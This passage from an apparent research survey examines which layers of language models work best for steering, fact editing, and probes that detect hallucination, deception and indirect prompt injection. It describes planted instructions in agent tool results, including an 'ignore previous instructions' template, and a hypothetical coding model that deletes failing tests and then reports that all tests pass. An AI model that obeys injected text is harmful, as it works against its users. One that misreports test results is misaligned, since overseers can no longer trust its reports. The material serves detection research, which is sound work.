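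Steering also affected the model's judgements of a transcript more than its own behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio had the steered model write replies, which Claude Haiku 4.5 scored from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On unfamiliar conversations, steering towards high stakes at $c$ = 2 gave an NIE of 1.34, but the score for the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On a set of role-played lies, the deception score stayed within 1.3 points of its unsteered value of 6.7. Steering at layers 11 to 15 works best for changing whether the model labels a transcript deceptive, but the layer sweep didn't measure deceptive behaviour, so other layers may work better for making the model deceive.

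Li and Subramani applied steering to inflection, which their probes could read at every layer. They added a vector for a grammatical form, such as the past tense, to the hidden states of 1,000 words. In most models, this changed over 95% of predictions at every layer. In Qwen2.5, the figure fell to between 60% and 70% about a tenth of the way through the layers. They acknowledge that the predictions came from a classifier trained on the hidden states, not from the language model's output. The experiment therefore shows that the vector can move a state across the classifier's boundary, but it doesn't show that later layers use inflection.

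Li and Subramani say the dip occurs because Qwen2.5's middle layers concentrate nearly all their variance in one dimension. This explanation seems incomplete, because GPT-2 and Pythia have the same concentration and the paper reports no dip for them.

### States the model never produces

A model's later layers learned to process the states that earlier layers normally produce. An intervention can create a state unlike any of these, and the output may change because the model is malfunctioning rather than because it uses the property being tested.

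Li and Subramani's steering vectors are an extreme case. For form $i$, they took the mean state $\mu_i$ and subtracted $\lambda$ times the average of the other forms' means, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 100. Suppose the means all share a large component $m$. It cancels when $\lambda$ is 1, but when $\lambda$ is 100 the vector contains $-99m$, and adding it moves a state near $m$ to near $-98m$, which no ordinary text would produce.

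Bajwa and Poesio's interventions were much smaller, with $c$ between −2 and 2, but still damaged the text. On the role-played lies, the coherence score fell from 6.25 without steering to 4.12 at $c$ = 2 and 2.96 at $c$ = −2. On sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at $c$ = 1 raised the behaviour score from about 1 to 9.71, while coherence fell to 2.88. The NIE at that setting was −0.53, so the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. Some of the high behaviour scores may reflect broken text that happened to repeat the user's claim, and no one has checked the scoring model against human raters.

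An NIE well above 1 is also a warning sign. On deception transcripts similar to the training data, steering at $c$ = 2 gave an NIE of 1.53, meaning the model was more confident of deception than it was for genuinely deceptive transcripts.

Patching is less prone to this problem because every swapped state comes from a real run, but the combination of states can still be abnormal. For example, after the state at the full stop is swapped, it reflects a sentence about Toronto, while the earlier tokens still come from a sentence about Chicago.

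### Where a fact is traced and where it can be edited

If interventions could show which layer stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject so that the model could no longer recall the answer. In an example about the Space Needle's location, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs at five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward network so that the model gives a new, false answer.

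The tracing effect at a layer explained 1.6% of the variance in how well edits to that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (correlation −0.13).

In the tests by Hase and colleagues, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably comes from the failure at the last layer, which left little other variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points, so near-perfect success rates can't fully explain why tracing added so little.

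Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to. An edit to a different layer can then override what those layers contribute. This is plausible because one layer's update to the residual stream can outweigh updates from others.

Later work supports choosing the editing layer by trying edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports that one fixed layer per model usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer's success rate on one dataset was 0.999, against 1.000 for the best layer per fact. The largest reported gap for that model was 0.826 against 0.890, on a dataset where the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.689. Choosing the fixed layer using a separate tenth of the data made little difference.

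Datta and colleagues found that using tracing to choose a layer for this purpose worked better than choosing one at random, although a rule based on each layer's gradients mostly worked better than tracing. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, since tracing could identify a reasonable layer for facts in general but not the best one for a particular fact.

How well tracing and editing agree also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a wider range of layers than tracing had identified. The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the wording of the prompt. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower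 and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings the prompt used.

Unlike a probe, a well-controlled intervention can therefore provide evidence that the model uses information in the state at that layer. It doesn't show that the information is stored only there, because the residual stream carries the same content through many layers and a change at any of them may affect the output. It also doesn't identify the best layer for a detector. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the steering layers for detection would have missed the best detection layer for two of the three behaviours.

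## Probes for hallucination, deception and injected instructions

A detector can work well on information that the model never uses, so researchers can't determine the best layer for it by intervening on the model. Instead, they train probes at different layers on labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. The choice of layer matters much more in some of these studies than in others. Almost any layer gives a nearly perfect score for detecting deception in Gemma 3, but for hidden malicious instructions in Qwen3.5-9B, the average layer scores 0.21 lower than the best one.

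### Hallucination

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a classifier that separates true from false statements using hidden states from a single layer. Levinstein and Herrmann found that SAPLMA misclassified negated versions of statements from its own training set, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's hidden states can hold information about its errors that its output doesn't reveal.

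Many later papers reported high scores on this task, but some of the benchmarks are easier than they look. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. As a control, they scored answers by how closely their wording matched the reference answer, without using a language model. This gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of general questions, and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three.

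The control has an advantage over a deployed detector because it uses the reference answer. A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a given probe relies on it. In a second, more convincing experiment, the paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 on answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself.

DRIFT takes the hidden states at four depths between 60% and 85%, averages them over the answer's tokens, and fits a penalised logistic regression to the differences between layers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested single layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80:

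| Layer | Relative depth | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 56 | 0.70 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 68 | 0.85 | 0.711 | 0.898 |
| All of the last four | – | 0.729 | 0.915 |
| Wording control | – | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On HaluBench, one of the two datasets without answers in the prompt, moving the probe from layer 16 to layer 68 reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 26% to 10%. The probe does worse than the wording control at layer 16 but much better at layer 68. The sweep stopped at 85% of the model's depth, so the best layer could be deeper.

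The TruthfulQA scores are harder to interpret because the best single layer beats the control by only 0.03. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat any result within 0.05 of the control as a likely artefact. Even the four-layer probe fails that test on TruthfulQA, although they describe its signal as real. They also say in one place that the control is at chance on HaluBench, but their main results list it at 0.77, so wording may explain part of the success there too.

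On the remaining dataset, RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46. SAPLMA scored this low even though the paper's version chose its layer by cross-validation. The paper says that no method scored outside 0.43 to 0.57 on this dataset, but its results include a 0.78 for a method that compares ten sampled answers. The task may therefore be more feasible than the paper suggests, at least for methods that can sample several answers.

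The best layers in these results are deeper than those in earlier studies. Aiersilan's best layers in Llama-3.1-8B were at relative depths of 0.41 to 0.56, and Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe peaked at 0.44 in the same model. But Sadeghi and Becker's peak score on TruthfulQA was 0.960, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes scored between 0.63 and 0.66 with the same model and benchmark. That gap of about 0.3 is nearly three times the 0.107 difference between the best and worst single layers in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's TruthfulQA sweep. How the answers are presented and which tokens the probe reads probably matter more than depth here, and they could also change which layer scores best.

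### Deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect deception. They gave the model each factual statement twice, once after a system prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learned to distinguish the two cases. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reportedly used layer 22 of 80, a relative depth of 0.28.

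The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on realistic tests, including one in which a model conceals insider trading. It also raised false alarms on honest replies, and a follow-up study found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. These problems may come from what the probe learns from the instructions, in which case using another layer wouldn't fix them.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports the most complete layer sweep. For its main dataset, Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions, once under a system prompt to be honest and once under a prompt to lie. The probe read the last token of each reply. As noted earlier, probe scores for all four model sizes passed 0.98 within the first 15 to 20% of layers and stayed above 0.996 from 30% onward. Resampling the data gave a 95% interval for the best layer of 1 to 32 in the 34-layer model and 9 to 61 in the 62-layer model.

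The paper excludes the first 30% of layers from selection because the system prompt alone determines the label, so a probe could learn to recognise "be honest" and "lie" without detecting anything about the reply. (Apollo's layer would fall just inside the excluded range, though in a different model.)

The exclusion can't remove the confound, however, because the residual stream can carry the same information about the prompt into every later layer. The paper's own data suggest that it does. In 29 to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected false answers should do worse on these replies. Here are the AUROCs at the chosen layers, both well above the cut-off:

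| Model | Layer | Replies without the correct answer | Replies with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The check for correct answers is crude. It counted a reply naming "World War II" as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". But such mistakes can't easily explain why the probe does equally well on replies that contain the correct answer.

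According to the paper, the probe more likely recognises the type of prompt, but it could instead be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. Settling the question would require examples of deception that no system prompt requested. Until then, the plateau only shows the layers at which an instruction to lie is readable, and other kinds of deception may be readable at different layers.

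The same study tested whether choosing a better layer could help a probe transfer between three kinds of deception: factual lies, role-played deception and statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Probes transferred badly. In the 27B model, a probe trained on factual lies scored 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's beliefs, far below chance.

The study then retrained each probe, on its original data, at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception. Average transfer fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27B model. The size of the change is uncertain because the starting averages don't match the paper's table of transfer scores, which gives 0.58 and 0.42 for the same six pairs. The results still give no sign that the wrong layer caused the failure to transfer.

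### How much variance the layer explains

Natarajan and colleagues measured the importance of the layer more directly. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive system prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
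|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The prompts determine which direction the probe learns. On one dataset where the model lies about facts it knows, the default prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, while prompts about being dishonest under pressure gave 0.697 at the same layer. Probes trained directly on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while the default instruction-pair probe averaged 0.689 across all ten. So the layer usually contained enough information to separate the examples, but the transferred probe used the wrong direction.

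Natarajan and colleagues tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers (counting from 0), at relative depths of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.76. The 2.7% figure therefore doesn't show that any layer of Gemma would work, since they tested no early layers and none of the last ten. If scores level off by the middle of the model, as they do in most of the earlier sweeps, all three layers would come from the same plateau.

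A share of variance is also different from the gap between the best and worst layer. With equal numbers of probes at each of $K$ layers, the layer's share is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2}{\text{variance of all the scores}}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average score at layer $k$ and $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. Suppose the 2,000 scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. A share of 2.7% would then mean that the layer averages have a standard deviation of $0.15 \times \sqrt{0.027}$ = 0.025. If the three averages were evenly spaced, the best would be 0.06 above the worst. For comparison, the best general-purpose prompts in the study improved on the default ones by an average of 0.032.

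The share of variance explained by the layer also depends on what else varies. If all the probes had used the same prompts and the other effects had stayed the same, the layer would have explained 2.7/29.4 = 9% of the variance in Gemma and 5.8/29.0 = 20% in Llama. Adding some very bad prompts would have pushed Gemma's share below 2.7% without making the layer any less important to someone using a good prompt.

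Averaging over prompts can even hide the layer's effect completely. If prompt A scores 0.80 at layer 20 and 0.70 at layer 31, while prompt B scores 0.70 and 0.80, the two layers have the same average. The layer then explains none of the variance, even though choosing the better layer for either prompt would raise its score by 0.10. Interactions like this between prompt and layer could account for some of the 23.6% of variance that remained unexplained in Gemma.

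The study shows that improving the training prompts is a better use of time than refining the choice among a few middle-to-late layers. This finding doesn't cover early or final layers.

### Injected instructions

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions planted by an attacker, such as a note at the end of a page telling the agent to send a link to one of the user's colleagues. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a separate linear probe at each layer of eight open models to detect it.

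The experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Each time the agent is about to respond, the probe reads the hidden state near the end of the prompt. The example counts as positive if the latest tool result (the page or email the agent just retrieved) contains an attack, whether or not the agent obeys it.

The training data came from two groups of tasks, two attack templates and two system prompts. For the hardest test, all three were new at once. These are the layers that scored best on that test, as Dong and colleagues number them:

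| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 0.06 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 0.28 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 0.29 | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 0.49 | 0.948 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 0.83 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 0.88 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 0.99 | 0.960 |

The peaks cover almost the whole range of depths, so no single relative depth would suit all eight models. Dong and colleagues state that they chose the peak layers on the test data, which makes them oracle layers. The paper also reports a score of 0.977 for Kimi-K3 elsewhere, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models shouldn't carry much weight.

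Probes scored high across a broad range of layers in some models, such as Qwen3-8B, but only in narrow ranges in others. In a comparison of probe designs on Qwen3-8B, linear probes at layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 all scored between 0.948 and 0.972, close to the peak of 0.976 at layer 34. A small neural network with skip connections scored between 0.810 and 0.955 at the same four layers, so the choice of layer mattered more for this more flexible probe.

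In Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, the average layer was far below the best. Dong and colleagues repeated the sweep at four neighbouring token positions, all close to the point where the agent starts its response:

| Position | Mean over all layers | Best layer | AUROC at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.777 | 7 | 0.933 |
| −1 | 0.718 | 2 | 0.926 |
| 0 | 0.837 | 14 | 0.925 |
| +1 | 0.843 | 7 | 0.944 |

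In Qwen3.5-9B, moving the probe by one token shifted the best layer from 2 to 14 and hardly changed the best score. In the base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, the best layer was 20, though the prompt format also differed. The peak at layer 2 is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3.5-9B detects attacks that early. In Qwen3-8B, changing the label also moved the best layer, from 34 when the attack had to be in the latest tool result to 11 when it could be anywhere earlier in the conversation.

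The test may also be easier than it sounds, because two of the four new attack templates reuse wording from a training attack, a long message that claims to come from the user. One removes the message's opening lines, and the other only adds a list of tool calls. A probe could detect both by recognising the wording from training. The other two templates, such as a plain command to ignore previous instructions, are better tests.

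A probe on Gemma-4-31B could use another shortcut, even at layer 0. The model's prompt usually ends with one token after a tool result and a different one otherwise. Every positive example follows a tool result, while the agent's first turn never does, so the last token alone could separate some negatives from the positives.

Random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59, but they can't use either shortcut. A classifier trained on the words of the tool result would be a stricter baseline, for the same reason that the layer-0 baseline was useful for grammar.

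### When the layer matters

These studies may be compatible if the layer matters little when a task is so easy that every layer scores close to perfectly, or when all the layers tested come from one plateau. It would then matter more when the signal is weak or the test data differ from the training data. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than the evidence for the second.

When AUROC is close to 1, it changes little even if some layers separate the classes much better than others. In the Gaussian model from the theory section, an AUROC of 0.996 corresponds to a whitened shift of 3.75 between the classes, and 0.9995 to a shift of 4.65. The same increase of 0.9, starting from a shift of 1, would raise AUROC from 0.76 to 0.91. A flat AUROC curve for deception in Gemma 3 is therefore compatible with considerable differences between layers, which could show up on a harder version of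 the task.

The measured effect of layer choice also depends heavily on the range of layers tested. On HaluBench, the best and worst single layers differ by 0.157 across the whole sweep, but by only 0.036 between 60% and 85% of the depth. Natarajan and colleagues sampled a similarly narrow range, so layer choice should have only a small effect in their results, even though they tested their probes on new kinds of deception.

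The effects of distribution shift and signal strength are less regular. This table compares the best layer with the average over the layers tested (all of them for injected instructions, and the six single layers for hallucination):

| Task | Model | Mean | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, training data | Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| Injected instructions, new settings | Qwen3-8B | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.028 |
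| Injected instructions, training data | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.015 |
| Injected instructions, new settings | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.718 | 0.926 | 0.208 |
| Hallucination, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.681 | 0.718 | 0.037 |
| Hallucination, HaluBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.898 | 0.053 |

The gap grows on new settings in both Qwen models, but it becomes large only in Qwen3.5-9B. A user could not have predicted this difference from the training scores, which are almost the same for the two models. The comparison overstates the effect of the new settings, because the training scores come from the examples the probes were fitted to. Unseen examples from the training settings would be a fairer baseline.

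A weak signal doesn't reliably make the choice of layer more important either. Every layer scores lower on TruthfulQA than on HaluBench, yet the gap between layers is smaller. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA detected little signal even with a layer chosen by cross-validation. The layer probably matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the property is easy to read from only some layers.

Distribution shift seems at first to have a large effect on probes of Gemma 3 27B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on the model's replies in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. A probe trained on ordinary replies at layer 27 had an average AUROC of 0.485 across the eight styles. In a later experiment, a probe trained on ordinary replies at layer 34 averaged 0.92. On ordinary replies, both layers are in the range where AUROC levels off above 0.996.

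But the 4B model's average also rose between the two experiments, from 0.76 to 0.91, and the paper mentions no change of layer for that model. Something else in the set-up probably changed too, so the layer may not explain the 27B model's recovery. A clearer result is that, with the layer fixed at 34, adding replies in four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four from 0.921 to 0.983.

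## Anomaly detectors fitted to normal text

An anomaly detector learns only from normal text, so it can't learn which deviations matter. A rare word, a grammatical mistake and a lie could each move a hidden state away from the normal mean, possibly at different layers. Early work on this question used BERT and similar encoders, whose base versions have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state.

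### Which mistakes raise surprise, and at which layers

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a Gaussian to the token states at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained on more data) and XLNet. About 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus were enough, and more made little difference. They defined the surprisal of a new state as its negative log likelihood:

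$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$$

Here $d$ is the state's Mahalanobis distance, $D$ is the number of dimensions and $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Within a layer, only $d$ varies from token to token, so surprisal and Mahalanobis distance rank tokens in the same order. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

The main test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The detector is correct on a pair if it gives the unacceptable sentence the higher surprisal. Accuracy peaked at layer 9 in BERT, 11 in RoBERTa and 6 in XLNet, and fell sharply at the last layer in all three. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy, at 0.830.

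This accuracy is weak evidence of how well the method would flag anomalies in practice. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so most of the ordinary variation cancels in the comparison. A detector in use has no corrected copy to compare with, and a long sentence usually has a higher total than a short one, regardless of grammar.

To compare kinds of mistake, Li and colleagues calculated a "surprisal gap", the average rise in surprisal divided by the standard deviation of the rises. If four faulty sentences score 1, 2, 3 and 6 points above their correct versions, the average is 3, the standard deviation is 1.9 and the gap is 1.6. In RoBERTa, the gap for grammatical mistakes appeared at layers 3 to 4. The gap for most semantic mistakes, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway", stayed low until about layer 9, and the gap for sentences that were merely implausible stayed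 near zero at every layer.

The table compares RoBERTa's Gaussian at layer 11 with the model's own word predictions. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Faulty sentence | Kind of mistake | Gaussian accuracy | Word-prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| These casseroles disgusts Kayla | Grammatical | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| The plane … laughed on the runway | Semantic | 0.906 | 0.981 |
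| Amanda was respected by some picture | Semantic | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime | Commonsense | 0.485 | 0.939 |
| Corey's hamster lifted a nearby backpack | Commonsense | 0.750 | 0.450 |

RoBERTa clearly encodes information about whom prosecutors accuse, but the Gaussian doesn't detect it. This is probably because the Gaussian describes which states occur in normal text, not which states fit the surrounding words. "Sheriffs" is an ordinary noun in an ordinary position, so its state can lie well inside the normal range. By contrast, a plural subject followed by "disgusts" almost never occurs in edited text. If this explanation is right, a fluent lie should be hard to detect for the same reason. The hamster sentences don't fit this pattern, but there were only 30 pairs.

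The ordering of anomaly types by layer depth is less certain than the RoBERTa results suggest. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical mistakes raised surprisal. Even in RoBERTa, one semantic test ("The pilot amazed the airplane") raised surprisal in early layers, as grammatical mistakes did.

In the low layers, surprisal mostly tracked word frequency, because common words had states near the centre of the Gaussian and rare words had states at the edge. A detector on a low layer may therefore raise false alarms over surnames and technical terms. This effect faded towards the top of all three models. The choice of normal text also affected scores. At layer 11 of RoBERTa, a Gaussian fitted to fiction scored 0.840 on BLiMP, compared with 0.797 for one fitted to academic prose.

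### Foreign text and disguised text

Text from another source is easier to detect, since the whole text can differ from the training data rather than just one word. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews or news. At each layer, they fitted one Gaussian per class, with a shared covariance, and scored each new text by how well it fit its best-matching class.

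Detectors could distinguish text from other datasets as early as layer 1. Layer 2 worked best for every combination of datasets, with an AUROC of at least about 0.85. In higher layers, some text from other datasets became harder to distinguish from normal text, such as short film reviews given to a classifier trained on long ones.

The pattern was the opposite for adversarial texts, which an attacker makes by swapping words for synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Detectors on the early layers could barely separate these texts from normal ones. AUROC jumped around layer 10, and the last layer was usually best, with scores of at least 0.7 or 0.8 for three of the attacks.

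Both results make sense given how the texts differ. Foreign text often has a different vocabulary, and this difference is already present in the token embeddings. An attacker keeps most of the vocabulary but selects texts for their effect on the output, and the classifiers were less confident about these texts. The states of these texts probably lie between the class clusters that fine-tuning creates in the layers near the top.

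Vocabulary may not explain all of the early success with foreign text. Chiang and Lee also compared word counts directly, and for some pairs of datasets the counts overlapped too much to tell the datasets apart. But they compared each text only with the average training text, which is a much cruder test than fitting a Gaussian with a full covariance.

No single layer suits both foreign and adversarial text, so Chiang and Lee proposed two detectors. The first flags foreign text by its distance at layer 2, and the second flags adversarial text by the classifier's low confidence.

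### Combining the scores of several layers

A user who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect could instead combine all the layers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tested this on about 180 pairs of normal and foreign datasets in four languages, again with fine-tuned encoders. The best single layer changed with the foreign dataset and the type of score. The paper's method has four steps:

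1. Run the new text and all the training texts through the model, and keep the hidden states at each layer.
2. Compute an anomaly score for each text at every layer and for every class. With 12 layers and 5 classes, that makes 60 scores per text.
3. For each class, treat the 12 scores as one point with 12 coordinates. Fit a second anomaly detector to the points from that class's training texts, and use it to score the new text's point.
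4. Keep the lowest of the 5 results, because a normal text should look normal for at least one class. Flag the text if this result is above a threshold.

The simplest score is based on cosine similarity. It finds the training text whose state points in the most similar direction and uses the negative of that similarity. This score ignores the classes, so each text has only 12 scores. (A training text must be left out of its own comparison, or its nearest match will always be itself.)

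The second detector can be an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. Another option is data depth, which projects the points onto many random directions, finds the share of training points on the emptier side of the new point in each direction, and averages these shares. Unusual points have a low depth. For example, if 3% of the training data lies beyond a point in one direction and 41% in another, its depth over those two directions is 22%.

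These are the average AUROCs for three ways of scoring each layer:

| How the layers are used | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Data depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Average of the scores | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Median of the scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Isolation forest on the scores | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Data depth on the scores | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Applying data depth to the cosine scores raised AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99, and on average this combination beat the oracle layer. However, it was the best of 15 that the paper compared on the same benchmark, and data depth lowered the Mahalanobis result from 0.92 to 0.81. The isolation forest is probably the safer choice, since it beat the last layer with all three scores.

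### Why a plain average can hurt

Averaging the Mahalanobis scores across layers lowered AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74, possibly because the scores differ in scale between layers. Suppose one layer gives normal texts an average score of 0 and foreign texts an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. That layer has an AUROC of 0.98. A second layer's scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging the two layers' scores gives an AUROC of 0.54, because nearly all the variation in the average comes from the noise.

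Dividing each layer's scores by their standard deviation would raise that to 0.93. But standardising can't make up for many useless layers. With one good layer and eleven that give only independent noise, the standardised average gets 0.73.

With an accurate covariance, squared Mahalanobis distances for normal Gaussian data would have the same scale at every layer, averaging 768 in a model with 768 dimensions. With few examples, the covariance estimate can be very inaccurate, especially in directions where it underestimates the variance. Some datasets in the benchmark have as many as 150 classes, which leaves less data to estimate each class's covariance. Cosine scores always lie between −1 and 1, so no layer can dominate their average to the same degree, and averaging them across layers did not hurt detection.

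Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. A single layer with extreme scores has little influence on the median, yet the median of the Mahalanobis scores did no better than the average, so several layers must have given poor or incompatible scores.

Averaging scores across layers can also lose the signal when anomalies score above normal text at some layers and below it at others. As the theory section showed, anomalies that vary less than normal text get lower distances. Suppose foreign texts score 3 points above normal at one layer and 3 points below it at another, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The two shifts cancel in the average, which has an AUROC of 0.5. A second detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance on the pair of scores has an AUROC of 0.99, because (3, −3) is far from the normal centre at (0, 0). Combining layers this way can therefore detect anomalies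 better than any individual layer.

The second detector should be trained on texts that weren't used to fit the first. With 2,000 Gaussian training texts in 768 dimensions, the squared distance averages about 768 for those texts but about 1,250 for new normal texts. A threshold based on the training texts would therefore flag almost every new text. Holding out part of the normal text avoids this.

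### Averaging the hidden states first

An alternative is to average the hidden states over the layers and compute a single score from the result. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, did this in a detector called TRUSTED. It compares the averaged state with the averaged states of training texts in the predicted class, using data depth. They tested it on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with four normal datasets, and also tried joining the layers' states end to end into one long vector:

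| States used | Data depth | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| All layers joined end to end | 0.961 | 0.904 |
| Average of all layers | 0.970 | 0.812 |

Using every layer improved detection with data depth but worsened it with the Mahalanobis distance. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged states may not be close enough to Gaussian for the Mahalanobis distance, while data depth assumes no particular distribution. Joining the layers also makes the Mahalanobis distance harder to fit, because twelve layers of 768 numbers make 9,216 dimensions, and a covariance matrix of that size takes far more data to estimate.

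The later benchmark of 180 pairs tested the same kind of averaging, and scores changed in the same directions. Averaging raised the score for data depth from 0.66 to 0.74 and lowered the score for Mahalanobis distance from 0.92 to 0.80. But 0.74 is far below the 0.970 that TRUSTED achieved on its original datasets. The gap may be because the new benchmark has more classes and more varied text, and takes the minimum over classes instead of using the predicted class. With data depth, averaging seems to be reliably better than using the last layer, but not reliably better than other detectors.

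Training the model longer can also change detection results, even at the same layer. In most of the settings Colombo and colleagues tested, detection got worse as fine-tuning continued, even after the classifier had stopped improving.

### Detecting unusual processing

In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to detect when a model produces a familiar kind of output for an unfamiliar reason. This is harder to spot than a foreign topic or odd grammar, which are visible in the text itself. For example, a coding model might report that all tests pass because it deleted the failing ones, rather than because the program works. The method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, records the model's internal activity on trusted cases and flags new cases where that activity differs. A supervisor wouldn't need to know in advance what the bad reason might be.

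In 2024, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. Even in Bob's context, linear probes could usually recover the correct answer from the hidden states, especially in middle layers. The probes were trained with labels for the correct answers, so this doesn't show that an anomaly detector would work best in those layers.

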